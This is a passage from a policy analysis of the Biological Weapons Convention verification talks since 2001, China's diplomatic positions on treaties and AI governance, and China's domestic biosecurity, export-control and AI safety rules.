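China backed a binding protocol in principle but resisted several of its more intrusive measures. Its negotiators opposed random visits, preferring visits agreed with the host, and wanted investigations to begin only after the council voted for them. They also sided with developing countries against separate export control groups. China's record in the talks is therefore more mixed than its present calls for verification might suggest, although a state can sincerely want inspections and still object to a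 particular design.

Some American analysts have argued that the talks would have failed even if Mahley had stayed silent, because states that wanted weaker export controls would have refused to agree until they got them. Nobody can test this claim. The number of delegations that had spoken for Tóth's text is evidence against it, but supporting a text as a basis for decisions is easier than ratifying it.

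### From collapse to a new group

The Ad Hoc Group could not continue without American support. Mahley told reporters that the existing duties remained, including the duty to punish private weapons-makers, in remarks published by the U.S. State Department (2001). The United States then proposed alternatives that relied largely on national laws. Weeks later, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The letters made biological attack a much more urgent concern for American officials but did not change their view of the protocol.

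The Fifth Review Conference met in November and December 2001. On the last day, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. European allies had not expected this, and most other delegations would not accept it. The conference adjourned for a year to avoid an open failure. In November 2002, members settled for annual meetings that could discuss a few agreed topics, such as national laws and disease surveillance, but had no power to negotiate. They never formally ended the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so it still exists.

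This arrangement lasted for two decades with small changes. Members set up a three-person secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, in 2006. In late 2021 the United States proposed a new expert group on ways to strengthen the treaty, and in December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created the BWC Working Group. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said its main result was breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock".

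The Working Group's task is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and recommend them to the next review conference, due in 2027. It has 15 meeting days a year and decides by consensus, so any one member can stop a decision. The table lists the group's seven topics and the main recommendations on each from its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated in October 2025. Delegates have since changed parts of the wording.

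| Topic | What the October 2025 draft recommended |
|---|---|
| Peaceful cooperation (Article X) | International networks of laboratories and of biosecurity teachers; a better database of offers and requests |
| Science and technology | National monitoring of new technologies; codes of conduct for scientists |
| Confidence-building | Training for states that struggle to complete their yearly reports; a review of the reporting forms every five years |
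| Compliance and verification | A new working group to develop measures |
| National implementation | Updated laws on dual-use materials and technologies; a contact point in each country |
| Help for a state harmed by a violation (Article VII) | A template for requesting help; a register of laboratories, teams and equipment |
| Institutions and money | A secretariat of seven instead of four; five-year budgets; further study of a permanent agency |

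The recommendations on these topics do not mention AI by name. The closest they come is a call for states to develop national measures against the misuse of biology "arising from emerging and converging technologies". A government could cite this in support of rules for AI developers, but the same sentence includes an instruction to take account of national circumstances, so each government can decide for itself.

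The draft also proposes two standing mechanisms. One would organise cooperation under Article X, with an advisory group of all members, a small steering group and a trust fund. The other would review science and technology. Its experts, serving in a personal capacity, would report on new developments, and temporary groups could study particular subjects, as the OPCW's group did with AI. Many developing countries care most about cooperation and many Western countries about scientific review, so delegates have kept the two texts closely parallel, and neither side is likely to accept one mechanism without the other.

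On verification, the draft would only start another negotiation. The new working group would consider declarations, on-site measures, ways of investigating allegations and a possible permanent agency, so all four of Tóth's tools would be under discussion again. It would meet for a proposed 20 days a year and report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Any treaty text would then need signatures and ratifications. Even on an optimistic reading, BWC inspectors are unlikely before the mid-2030s, and AI models will have gone through many generations by then.

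### The quarrels of 2026

Members had hoped to finish in 2025, fifty years after the Convention took effect. That year's December session ended without a final report, according to the analyst Richard Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025). The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, added a session in February 2026, using days taken from the August session.

Meyer's staff mark the draft in green where delegates have agreed the text in a formal session and in yellow where they have agreed it informally. When the August session closed, the secretariat counted 93.5% of the text as green or yellow (Guthrie, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026). That figure overstates how close the members are to a deal, because the remaining text contains the hardest disputes. Even green text is provisional, since delegates can go back on it if they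 can't agree on the whole draft. Yellow text has proved even less secure. On the opening day in August, several delegations refused in the formal meeting to confirm wording they had accepted in private, and Meyer sent everyone home early to think about whether "they want to be serious".

Negotiators disagree about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which the chair took from the 2022 mandate, where it had been chosen so as not to decide the matter in advance. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie reports that some delegates reject the word "possible" because, in their view, no verification system can work unless it is binding. Others reply that a binding core could have voluntary additions, so the new group should be free to consider both. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase from the other direction. It would normally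 have to seek the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a binding agreement, but not for a voluntary measure.

Delegates also disagree about what to verify. In February the United States wanted to limit the work to Article I, the ban itself, and Article II, which requires states to destroy existing weapons. Some delegations wanted verification of "all provisions", which would include Article X's promise of cooperation and so let them challenge export restrictions as violations. Others pointed out that Article III, on transfers, also contains prohibitions. By the end of the August session, a compromise that borrowed wording from Article I had settled almost all of the remaining sub-paragraphs in this part of the draft. This was progress on the subject that had divided members most since 2001, but it covers only what the next group would discuss.

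Transfer controls have been harder to agree on. Importing states want a way to contest refused export licences, and exporting states want to keep the final decision. The draft deals with this partly under the heading of "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term for sanctions that a state imposes without Security Council approval. In the closing meeting India, which was mediating, named the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. They disagreed over whether an advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation, and whether states face "challenges" or "obstacles" to it, according to an automatic UN transcript of the meeting. "Will" would create a regular occasion for criticising refusals, and "obstacles" implies that someone created them. States could use the same occasion to complain about restricted access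 to biological AI tools. Members did agree on one paragraph about transfer restrictions, by quoting earlier review conferences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described the issue as deeply contested in September.

The third dispute is about consensus. The Working Group must decide by consensus, and some members want the same rule for the bodies it would create. Russia has insisted on keeping the question open in the text on the science mechanism, while Germany has asked for brackets around the words "by consensus". If the scientific experts had to agree unanimously, one of them could block a finding that embarrassed their own government, for instance about a new AI capability. Some governments fear that, without this rule, a majority of experts could issue politically loaded conclusions in the treaty's name. Some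 delegates who want consensus reports would accept a report that sets out differing opinions, which would remove much of both dangers. Members also disagree about whether their annual meeting can take decisions about the new mechanisms or must leave them to the review conference, which meets every five years and would be too slow to direct a body that follows AI.

Objections no longer follow the blocs of 2001. Guthrie wrote before the August session that Iran and Russia had raised the objections in recent sessions, while most delegations broadly supported the draft. During the session, the United States was often the holdout. It opposed letting donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund, although every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. It also asked to delete a reference to the Tianjin Guidelines, which China favours. When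 Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same proposal, Meyer remarked that they rarely agreed. The whole meeting accepted an updated version that afternoon.

It is unclear why American behaviour shifted. President Trump proposed an AI-based verification system for the Convention in September 2025, and *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025) described the renewed attention to verification as a chance to modernise the treaty. In the Working Group, however, the United States has remained cautious about binding measures and broad mandates. A government can want better detection technology and still oppose an international agency that uses it, but other delegations have found this combination hard to interpret.

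### What is left to decide

Bencini warned the August meeting that if members fail to agree, "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that many governments would then pay for four more years of talks. He had heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum would work better, and he names the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so the bargain between inspections and technology would no longer apply. But because it covers only use, it could support investigations of attacks and scientific advice about them, but hardly inspections of laboratories before an attack.

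The Working Group's tenth and last session is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, 2026). The annual meeting of members follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference. If the Working Group adopts its report, Meyer wants the review conference to put parts of it into effect at once, so that members do not have to wait until 2032.

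## What does China ask for, and why does it prefer treaties?

China has asked for a verification mechanism in each of its main recent statements on the BWC, but its officials rarely connect that request with AI. China has separate policies on AI and on biological and chemical weapons. It pursues both through the United Nations, and in both it complains that a small group of countries writes rules for everyone else.

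### The four requests

China's first request is for a binding protocol to the BWC. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2024), China's disarmament ambassador, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Working Group should prepare the way for "a legally binding protocol, with a verification mechanism". He mentioned a Chinese working paper on the subject and supported Kazakhstan's proposal for a specialised body. He also urged "some countries" to stop obstructing verification, almost certainly meaning the United States.

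His wording a year later was more cautious. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, encouraged the group to agree on measures "including possible legally binding ones", which echoes the group's 2022 mandate. China's position had probably not changed, because the following month the State Council, in its white paper on arms control, and the Foreign Ministry, in a speech in Guangzhou, both asked again for a binding protocol. The ministry had read the mandate generously from the start. The Chinese state broadcaster reported in December 2022 that the ministry's spokesperson said the review conference had promoted compliance through "formulating legally-binding measures" (CGTN, 2022), omitting the word "possible", which delegates are still arguing about.

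None of these statements describes what inspectors would do, which sites they could enter, or whether military laboratories would be open to them. China resisted other delegations on these questions in the 1990s.

China's second request is for full use of the existing instruments, the CWC and Resolution 1540. China's State Council Information Office reports that China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and that 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. But China does not support everything the OPCW does. In 2018 a majority of members gave the organisation the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and Shen wants it to avoid "attribution efforts that exceed the Convention's mandate". China has also helped run four training courses for officials in Asia and the Pacific who work on Resolution 1540. The State Council Information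 Office warns that scientific progress has made the risk of non-state actors acquiring these weapons "more multifaceted".

China's third request is that governments do this work through the UN. In the white paper, China extends this request to new technologies, including AI. It argues that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms or serve as an excuse for sanctions.

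China's fourth request is access to technology for peaceful purposes. In 2021 China introduced a General Assembly resolution calling for the removal of "undue restrictions" on trade in technology, and the Assembly has passed it three times. Shen asks states to carry out this resolution together with Resolution 1540, Article X of the BWC and the matching article of the CWC. Under that reading, a government that tightens its export controls also owes other countries more cooperation.

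### What Chinese officials say about AI and weapons

The AI chapter of China's white paper covers only military uses, such as autonomous weapons. China wants humans to keep control of weapons and every state to follow the laws of war, but the chapter doesn't discuss chatbots or biological AI tools that could help somebody make a pathogen. The biosecurity chapter warns that people could misuse new biotechnologies but doesn't mention AI. Only the chapter on chemical weapons connects AI with weapons of mass destruction, in a single clause about dual-use chemicals.

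Shen's 2025 statement follows the same pattern. He asked for action on AI when discussing chemical weapons, and recommended the Tianjin Guidelines for the misuse of biotechnology. The official who came closest to connecting AI with verification of the BWC spoke at a workshop for Southeast Asian governments in Guangzhou in November 2025. In *Remarks at the Opening Ceremony of the Second Regional Workshop* (2025), from China's Foreign Ministry, the speaker said that the convergence of AI with biotechnology brings new risks. The speaker later regretted the lack of arrangements for verifying the BWC and countering bioterrorism, and added that norms were lagging behind technology, but didn't claim that a protocol would deal with AI or explain how it could.

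Beijing Daily's *中方如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 15 September 2026 how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China took AI's risks seriously and pointed to a domestic safety framework published the day before. He did not mention biological weapons or the BWC. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him in English as saying, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own." He wanted the UN to play the main role.

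Guo had responded more sharply the day before, when a reporter asked about calls by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others to slow AI development. Amodei had also described Chinese AI as a threat to American security. Guo replied that "spreading threat narratives" and provoking confrontation would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Beijing therefore sees American warnings about AI partly as competitive moves, which may be one reason its spokesperson declined to discuss the biological risk itself.

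Chinese officials talk about AI more freely when discussing chemical weapons, and often describe it as a benefit. At a September 2026 workshop in Hangzhou with nearly 50 participants from 31 countries, Xie Yuansheng, a vice minister of industry, offered to develop shared AI tools "useful for the prohibition of chemical weapons" and help poorer countries use them, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

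Chinese specialists outside government have gone further. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued a joint statement with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. NTI and CACDA (2026) called for international assessments of risks where AI meets the life sciences, investment in "technical guardrails" against misuse, and a shared commitment by governments to prioritise misuse by non-state actors. CACDA doesn't make Chinese policy, but its signature is evidence that Chinese arms controllers see no conflict between treaties and safeguards built into the technology.

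China is commonly described as favoring treaties as the way to prevent AI-enabled weapons. This is a fair inference from two sets of documents, since China wants the treaties strengthened and objects to leaving AI to companies. But Chinese officials have not published a proposal for how the BWC should treat an AI model.

### The Tianjin Guidelines

China's most specific contribution to preventing the misuse of biology is a set of voluntary guidelines for scientists' conduct, which an American university helped write. China and Pakistan proposed a model code of conduct in a 2016 paper to BWC members, who discussed it for several years without agreeing. In January 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of some 140 science academies, took up the work. Both the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the US State Department supported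 the project, according to *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (Bugos, 2021). Scientists from four continents commented on drafts at two workshops, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the final version that July.

The ten headings appear in China's Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021).

| Heading | What it asks, in summary |
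|---|---|
| Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful ends and guard against its misuse |
| Laws and norms | Know and obey the rules, including the ban on biological weapons |
| Responsible conduct of research | Act with integrity and recognise that others could turn the work to harm |
| Respect for research participants | Protect the people and animals involved in studies |
| Research process management | Weigh biosecurity risks at every stage of a project |
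| Education and training | Teach staff and students about these risks |
| Dissemination of findings | Balance the benefits of publishing against possible harm |
| Public engagement | Explain both the promise and the dangers of the science |
| Role of institutions | Keep expertise, equipment and facilities from malicious use |
| International cooperation | Work with foreign colleagues towards peaceful uses |

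A university or funding body can adapt these principles for its own code. Nobody inspects whether it does, and a scientist who ignores them faces no penalty unless an employer or national law provides one. AI is not among the headings, but a team that trains a model on viral genomes is doing biological research and could apply all ten, especially those on managing risk and publishing results. The drafters were writing less directly for companies that sell general-purpose chatbots.

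China and Pakistan then sought the treaty members' approval. In September 2021 they proposed that the coming review conference endorse the guidelines, encourage their voluntary use, and have members report on progress at the following conference. The State Department told Bugos that the academies' endorsement was "an excellent first step" but did not comment on China's move to bring the text into the BWC. The pandemic delayed the conference until late 2022, when members met but did not endorse the guidelines. China has had more success regionally. Participants in the Guangzhou workshop endorsed the guidelines as a "practical model", according to China's Foreign Ministry.

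The dispute resumed in the Working Group in August 2026, over a sentence about the guidelines in its draft report. An earlier version of the sentence had said "endorse", and the current one said "acknowledge". According to CBW Events, the United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran suggested that the group "take note" of the guidelines instead. China replied that it had already given up "endorse" and could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". In UN drafting, endorsing a text means approving it, acknowledging it means recognising it with less commitment, and taking note of it means recording little more than that it exists.

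The sentence would not have obliged American laboratories to do anything. Guthrie records no American reason for the proposal and no settlement later that week. Washington may not have wanted an international report to promote a text named after a Chinese city, even a text it had helped to produce. It may equally have been trimming the report, since it queried other passages in the same session. The guidelines are China's clearest evidence that it contributes ideas on biosecurity as well as criticism, and the deletion would have removed them from the report.

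### Accusations in both directions

The United States doubts that China is complying with the BWC, the treaty China wants to strengthen. The State Department reports each year on whether other countries comply with arms control agreements. In 2021 it concluded that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme and was "in violation" of the BWC. It wrote only that China's activities with dual-use applications "raise concerns", according to legislative text published by GovInfo, the US government's document service. Bugos reports that the department was worried about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions but kept further details classified.

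Later reports added details. The 2022 edition alleged that China had continued offensive work until 1987, three years after joining the Convention, and had not disclosed the full extent of that work. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had also refused for a second year to meet American counterparts about the matter. According to The Washington Times (2024), the 2024 edition described "possible development of toxins for military purposes" and, for the first time, military research on marine toxins. The U.S. State Department (2025) report again has a separate entry for China under the BWC.

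China rejects these claims. A Chinese spokesperson quoted in China Daily called the 2023 report "completely unfounded and purely fabricated". He in turn accused the United States of obstructing the BWC protocol and setting up hundreds of biological laboratories around the world.

China made the same countercharge in May 2021, when the Biden administration said it would re-examine whether COVID-19 had come from a Chinese laboratory. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian replied by asking about Fort Detrick, an American army research site, and "over 200 U.S. biolabs". The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group that tracks foreign information campaigns, described this as denial and deflection. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Zhao demanded that Washington say which viruses its laboratories there held. Fortune (2022) noted that he offered no evidence for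 his accusations. According to PolitiFact, American officials answered that the Pentagon had helped Ukraine's health ministry improve its own public health laboratories since 2005, and the White House said the United States was in full compliance with both treaties.

In June 2026 the US intelligence director's office declassified a report on American involvement in foreign laboratories. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, presented the report as an admission that Washington had "deployed" more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Paying for or equipping a foreign laboratory is not evidence of a weapons programme, but the size of the network gives other governments reasonable grounds to ask what the laboratories do.

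The American charges are more specific than the Chinese ones, but outsiders can't check them, because the supporting evidence is secret and toxin research also has medical and protective uses. China's claims about weapons work in Ukraine had no published support. Both governments say they comply, and the BWC gives neither a routine way to prove it. These disputes are therefore a reason to want verification, whichever government is telling the truth.

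### Why treaties?

Chinese officials say they prefer treaties for legal reasons. A treaty creates the same duties for every member, and a verification mechanism shows whether members keep them. The 701 chemical inspections support this explanation, because accepting inspectors costs money and exposes industry to foreign scrutiny. China's refusal of compliance meetings, if the State Department's account is accurate, is evidence against it, as are China's objections to naming the users of chemical weapons. China also doesn't insist on binding law everywhere. It has proposed a draft treaty with Russia on weapons in outer space, but for military AI it asks in the white paper for a "governance framework based on broad consensus", which could be entirely voluntary. Respect for law may explain what China wants for the BWC, but it can't explain why China prefers the UN on AI, where it hasn't asked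 for a treaty.

Equal standing explains more of China's preference for treaties. Under the developer route, a few companies, most of them American, decide what a user anywhere in the world may ask a leading model. Governments whose citizens use those models have no vote on the rules. In the BWC, every member takes part, and the consensus rule lets any of them block a decision. Guo's remark about single countries and enterprises fits this explanation, as does the Guangzhou speaker's call for "equal participation of all countries". Equal standing also explains why China prefers UN talks on AI that would produce no treaty.

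China's commitment to equality has limits. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto an investigation of itself under Article VI of the BWC. It has also accepted a bilateral channel with Washington. In September 2026, a reporter asked whether the new China–US AI dialogue meant that Beijing was moving towards the American model. Guo said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*. Beijing seems to want a seat wherever others make rules, and the UN is where it is sure of one.

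China also has a more material interest in access to technology. It isn't a member of the Australia Group, and the United States has sanctioned Chinese institutions. In 2021 the US Commerce Department penalised the Chinese military's medical academy (The Washington Times, 2025). A treaty that promises exchange gives China a legal basis to complain, which it would lack if controls were purely national. It also brings China allies, because many developing countries have the same grievance. Guo told reporters in October 2026 that all countries should gain the underlying capacity to develop AI independently, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026). Developer safeguards that restrict users by country work against that goal.

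China accepts export controls in principle. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, and has its own control list for dual-use goods. It objects to export-control groups it has not joined and to controls aimed at it. This position is self-interested, but its legal argument has supporters elsewhere. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, calls the Australia Group's lists an important tool that "cannot validly substitute for universal treaty obligations". A protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention might not loosen the controls anyway, since the 2001 draft left them in place.

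Critics in Washington tend to suspect a fourth motive, to embarrass the United States. Every call for a protocol reminds listeners that the United States rejected the last one, and China complained most loudly about overseas laboratories when it was itself under scrutiny over COVID-19. The suspicion is well founded for Zhao's press conferences but less so for the formal proposals. The white paper attacks "a certain country" for leaving missile treaties, yet its biosecurity chapter does not complain about the 2001 rejection or about laboratories. China also supported a binding protocol during the 1990s, before there was an American rejection to exploit. Rivalry with Washington has probably led China to make the request more loudly, but it is probably not the reason for the request.

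The last explanation is that China gives up little by asking. While the United States opposes a binding agreement, Beijing can call for inspections of biological sites without preparing to receive them. Its recent statements are consistent with this, since supporting verification in general doesn't commit a government to accept any particular inspection. That doesn't prove China is insincere. European governments also give up little by supporting verification while Washington resists, and few people accuse them of bluffing. But China has been less willing than they were to accept intrusive measures when governments were negotiating an actual text.

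China's behaviour in a negotiation would distinguish between these explanations better than more speeches would. If the Working Group agrees in December to start negotiating on-site measures, Chinese delegates will have to say whether foreign visitors could enter the military medical institutions that the State Department has named.

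## How does China apply its approach at home?

China's domestic law is strictest about the physical side of biological and chemical weapons: pathogens, laboratories, equipment and exports. Its binding rules for AI developers deal mainly with the content chatbots provide to the public, and the documents that address weapons knowledge are advisory. China has no single AI act like the European Union's. Li Qiang, a military law scholar who contributed to a March 2026 Tsinghua University report on AI misuse by non-state actors, describes a patchwork of laws, State Council regulations and ministry rules. All three are binding but differ in rank.

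### Pathogens and laboratories

The Biosecurity Law took effect on 15 April 2021. Legislators amended it in April 2024, mainly to move responsibility for human genetic resources to the National Health Commission, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026), a compliance guide for drug companies.

Article 61 of China's Biosecurity Law bans developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also bans helping others "in any way" to develop or acquire them (official English text, China Daily, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020). Unlike the BWC's ban on assistance, this ban also covers help to a private person.

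The law grades biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk by the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Ministries set the criteria and publish directories of the activities in each grade. Only an organisation legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work. It must first obtain approval or file a record with the authorities, then assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan.

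China grades pathogens separately by how infectious and harmful they are. A laboratory must have the protection level its pathogen requires, and experiments on highly dangerous pathogens also need approval from health or agriculture officials at provincial level or above. Police supervise security at laboratories with high protection levels, whose directors must approve everyone who enters. Organisations that buy or import equipment or biological materials on official control lists must register the purchase so that the authorities can trace it.

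Private individuals may not own anything on those lists, set up a pathogen laboratory or carry out pathogen experiments. Someone trying to make a biological weapon at home would therefore break the law early on. If the authorities found out, they could step in without proving what the experiments were for.

Anyone who does research the state prohibits faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan (roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million). If the work earned 1 million yuan or more, the fine is 10 to 20 times the earnings. The managers responsible also pay up to 200,000 yuan each and lose the right to do such work for ten years or for life. An individual who owns listed equipment or runs a pathogen experiment can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The fine for breaking the general safety norms for biotechnology research is much lower, at 20,000 to 200,000 yuan.

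The law sets no specific fine for breaking the weapons ban, and leaves crimes to the criminal courts. According to China's Foreign Ministry, a 2001 amendment to the Criminal Law made it an offence to illegally make, trade, transport, store or release toxic substances or infectious pathogens. Separate regulations from 1995 control the chemicals on the CWC's schedules.

These rules show little about how officials enforce them. In one case that the authorities have publicised, which did not involve weapons, customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a network in 2025 that had smuggled more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women out of the country, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. China treats foreign access to its citizens' genetic material as a biosecurity threat in its own right, and the law has a chapter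 on it.

### Exports

China passed the Export Control Law in October 2020, and it took effect that December. New regulations on dual-use items and a single control list followed in December 2024, replacing separate rules for different kinds of goods, including the 2002 biological export rules.

Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Ministry for anything on the list. The list includes dangerous human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons, equipment for producing or handling them, and related software and technology. Applicants must document who the foreign buyer is and what the goods are for. The buyer must promise not to change that use or pass the goods on without the Chinese government's permission. If a buyer breaks the promise, the ministry can restrict or ban further sales to it.

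Under the law's catch-all rule, an exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the item might be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. China's system resembles those of Western governments in its main parts, although China has complained about the Australia Group.

### Do these laws bind an AI developer?

Neither law specifically regulates AI models, but both could apply to one. The Biosecurity Law defines biotechnology broadly, as work that uses science and engineering to understand, alter, synthesise or use living things. Training a model to design proteins arguably fits that definition. The company may or may not need approval, depending on how the ministries' directories grade work done entirely on a computer. Once the company makes and tests the model's designs in a laboratory, the law clearly applies.

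Article 61 would also cover a company that knowingly let its chatbot help someone make a biological weapon. Like other laws on assisting a crime, it is harder to apply when no employee saw the exchange, and the phrase "in any way" does not specify what the company must have known.

The Export Control Law covers technical data as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside China. A model could therefore need a licence if officials considered it technology for a listed item or, under the law's catch-all rule, if the developer should have known that a foreign customer wanted it for weapons. But the catch-all rule was written for exports to a known buyer, and a company that publishes a model online for anyone to download has no particular buyer to check.

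### Binding rules for AI

The rules that most clearly bind AI companies are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data and keep illegal content out of the answers. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must restrict or stop that user's access, keep records and report the case. A service that could influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

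Weapons instructions could count as illegal content, which would give providers a legal reason to block them. But the Measures do not require providers to test whether a model makes it easier for a novice to build such a weapon, and they exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules.

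Legislators added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The provision, which Li quotes, calls in general terms for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for stricter rules later but sets no specific test for developers.

China's ethics review measures, in force since December 2023, are more concrete. Organisations whose research in the life sciences, medicine or AI touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee. Projects of certain listed types also need a second review by outside experts. The list includes creating new species with major effects on health or the environment, and developing AI systems that can mobilise public opinion. It does not name models that design biological sequences.

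### Guidance on weapons knowledge

China's most direct official treatment of AI and weapons knowledge is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is non-binding. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework.

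Among nearly 30 risks, the framework lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". According to China Daily, it says developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about such weapons. It also warns that terrorists could get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering.

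The framework's countermeasures include excluding sensitive data on these weapons from training. This would reduce what a model learns, but it would not stop the model from finding the same material when it searches for documents. Preventing that would require controls on what the system can search and filters on its answers. For models with published weights, the proposed remedy is closer assessment of how security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying".

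Even so, the framework connects AI with biological weapons more directly than Chinese diplomats have done when discussing the BWC. China wants treaties to govern what states do, but its own regulators turned to developer safeguards to address what a model might teach a terrorist.

Guidance can quickly become binding rules in China. The first version of the framework appeared in September 2024, and TC260 published a draft plan for the supporting standards four months later. By October 2025, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework grades these risks by how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

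Published standards are not always compulsory, however. The national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect in November 2025, but the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means that it is only recommended. In 2026 the national standards administration ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, and the first one listed covers the safety of AI agents (国家标准委, 2026). These standards are still planned, and none yet requires developers to test for weapons risks. The safety framework that Guo Jiakun cited in September 2026 is also newer than Version 2.0.

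### What companies and laboratories do themselves

In July 2025, 18 Chinese companies published details of their safety work under an industry alliance's AI safety commitments, which cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on advanced AI. Li reports that the companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise their safety teams, test models with simulated attacks and respond to emergencies. That September, the Cyber Security Association of China launched a further self-discipline initiative with Alibaba, Baidu, Kuaishou and other companies.

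The commitments let outsiders compare what companies claim to do, but they do not show how well the safeguards work against someone seeking a weapon. Li's examples of company practice concern unlawful apps, training data, false information, content labels and advice on medicine, finance and children. None is about biological or chemical weapons. Companies may be working on safeguards against these weapons without publicising it, but the examples are not evidence that they are.

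The most developed Chinese scheme for weapons risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, covers biological and chemical threats along with cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A developer whose model is below the yellow line can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and limit access, and past the red line it should suspend development or deployment.

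The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and reported that none had crossed a red line. But for most of them, it could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it said firmer conclusions would need more detailed study. Western developers cited similar uncertainty when they added safeguards in 2025. The results show that Chinese researchers can run these evaluations, but companies do not have to follow the framework.

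Some Chinese experts want the rules to require more of companies. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published Li's chapter, recommends restricted release for models with proven abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. She also wants companies to consult outside biosecurity experts before they publish a model's weights, and to open up access in stages.

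### One release, step by step

Suppose a company in Shanghai has built a chatbot that answers expert questions about viruses and can operate protein-design software. It wants to offer the chatbot to the Chinese public and publish the model's weights. The table separates what the law requires from what the company may choose to do.

| Step | Compulsory? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use Chinese human genetic data in a project with a foreign partner | Yes, with government approval in most cases | Biosecurity Law |
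| Make and test the model's biological designs | Yes, the laboratory and safety rules apply; higher-risk work needs approval or filing | Biosecurity Law |
| Put the project through ethics review | Yes, if the research raises sensitive ethical questions | Ethics review measures |
| Remove weapons-related material from the training data | No | Framework 2.0 recommends it |
| Test whether the model would help someone make a weapon | No specific duty | Industry commitments; the Shanghai framework |
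| Open the chatbot to the public in China | Yes, usually with a security assessment and algorithm registration | Generative AI measures |
| Publish the weights | No general approval; export rules might apply | Export Control Law |
| Act on illegal use and report it | Yes, for the public service | Generative AI measures |

The company could therefore complete every step that the law clearly requires without measuring whether its chatbot helps people make weapons. A regulator might ask about this during the security assessment, but the Measures do not require it to.

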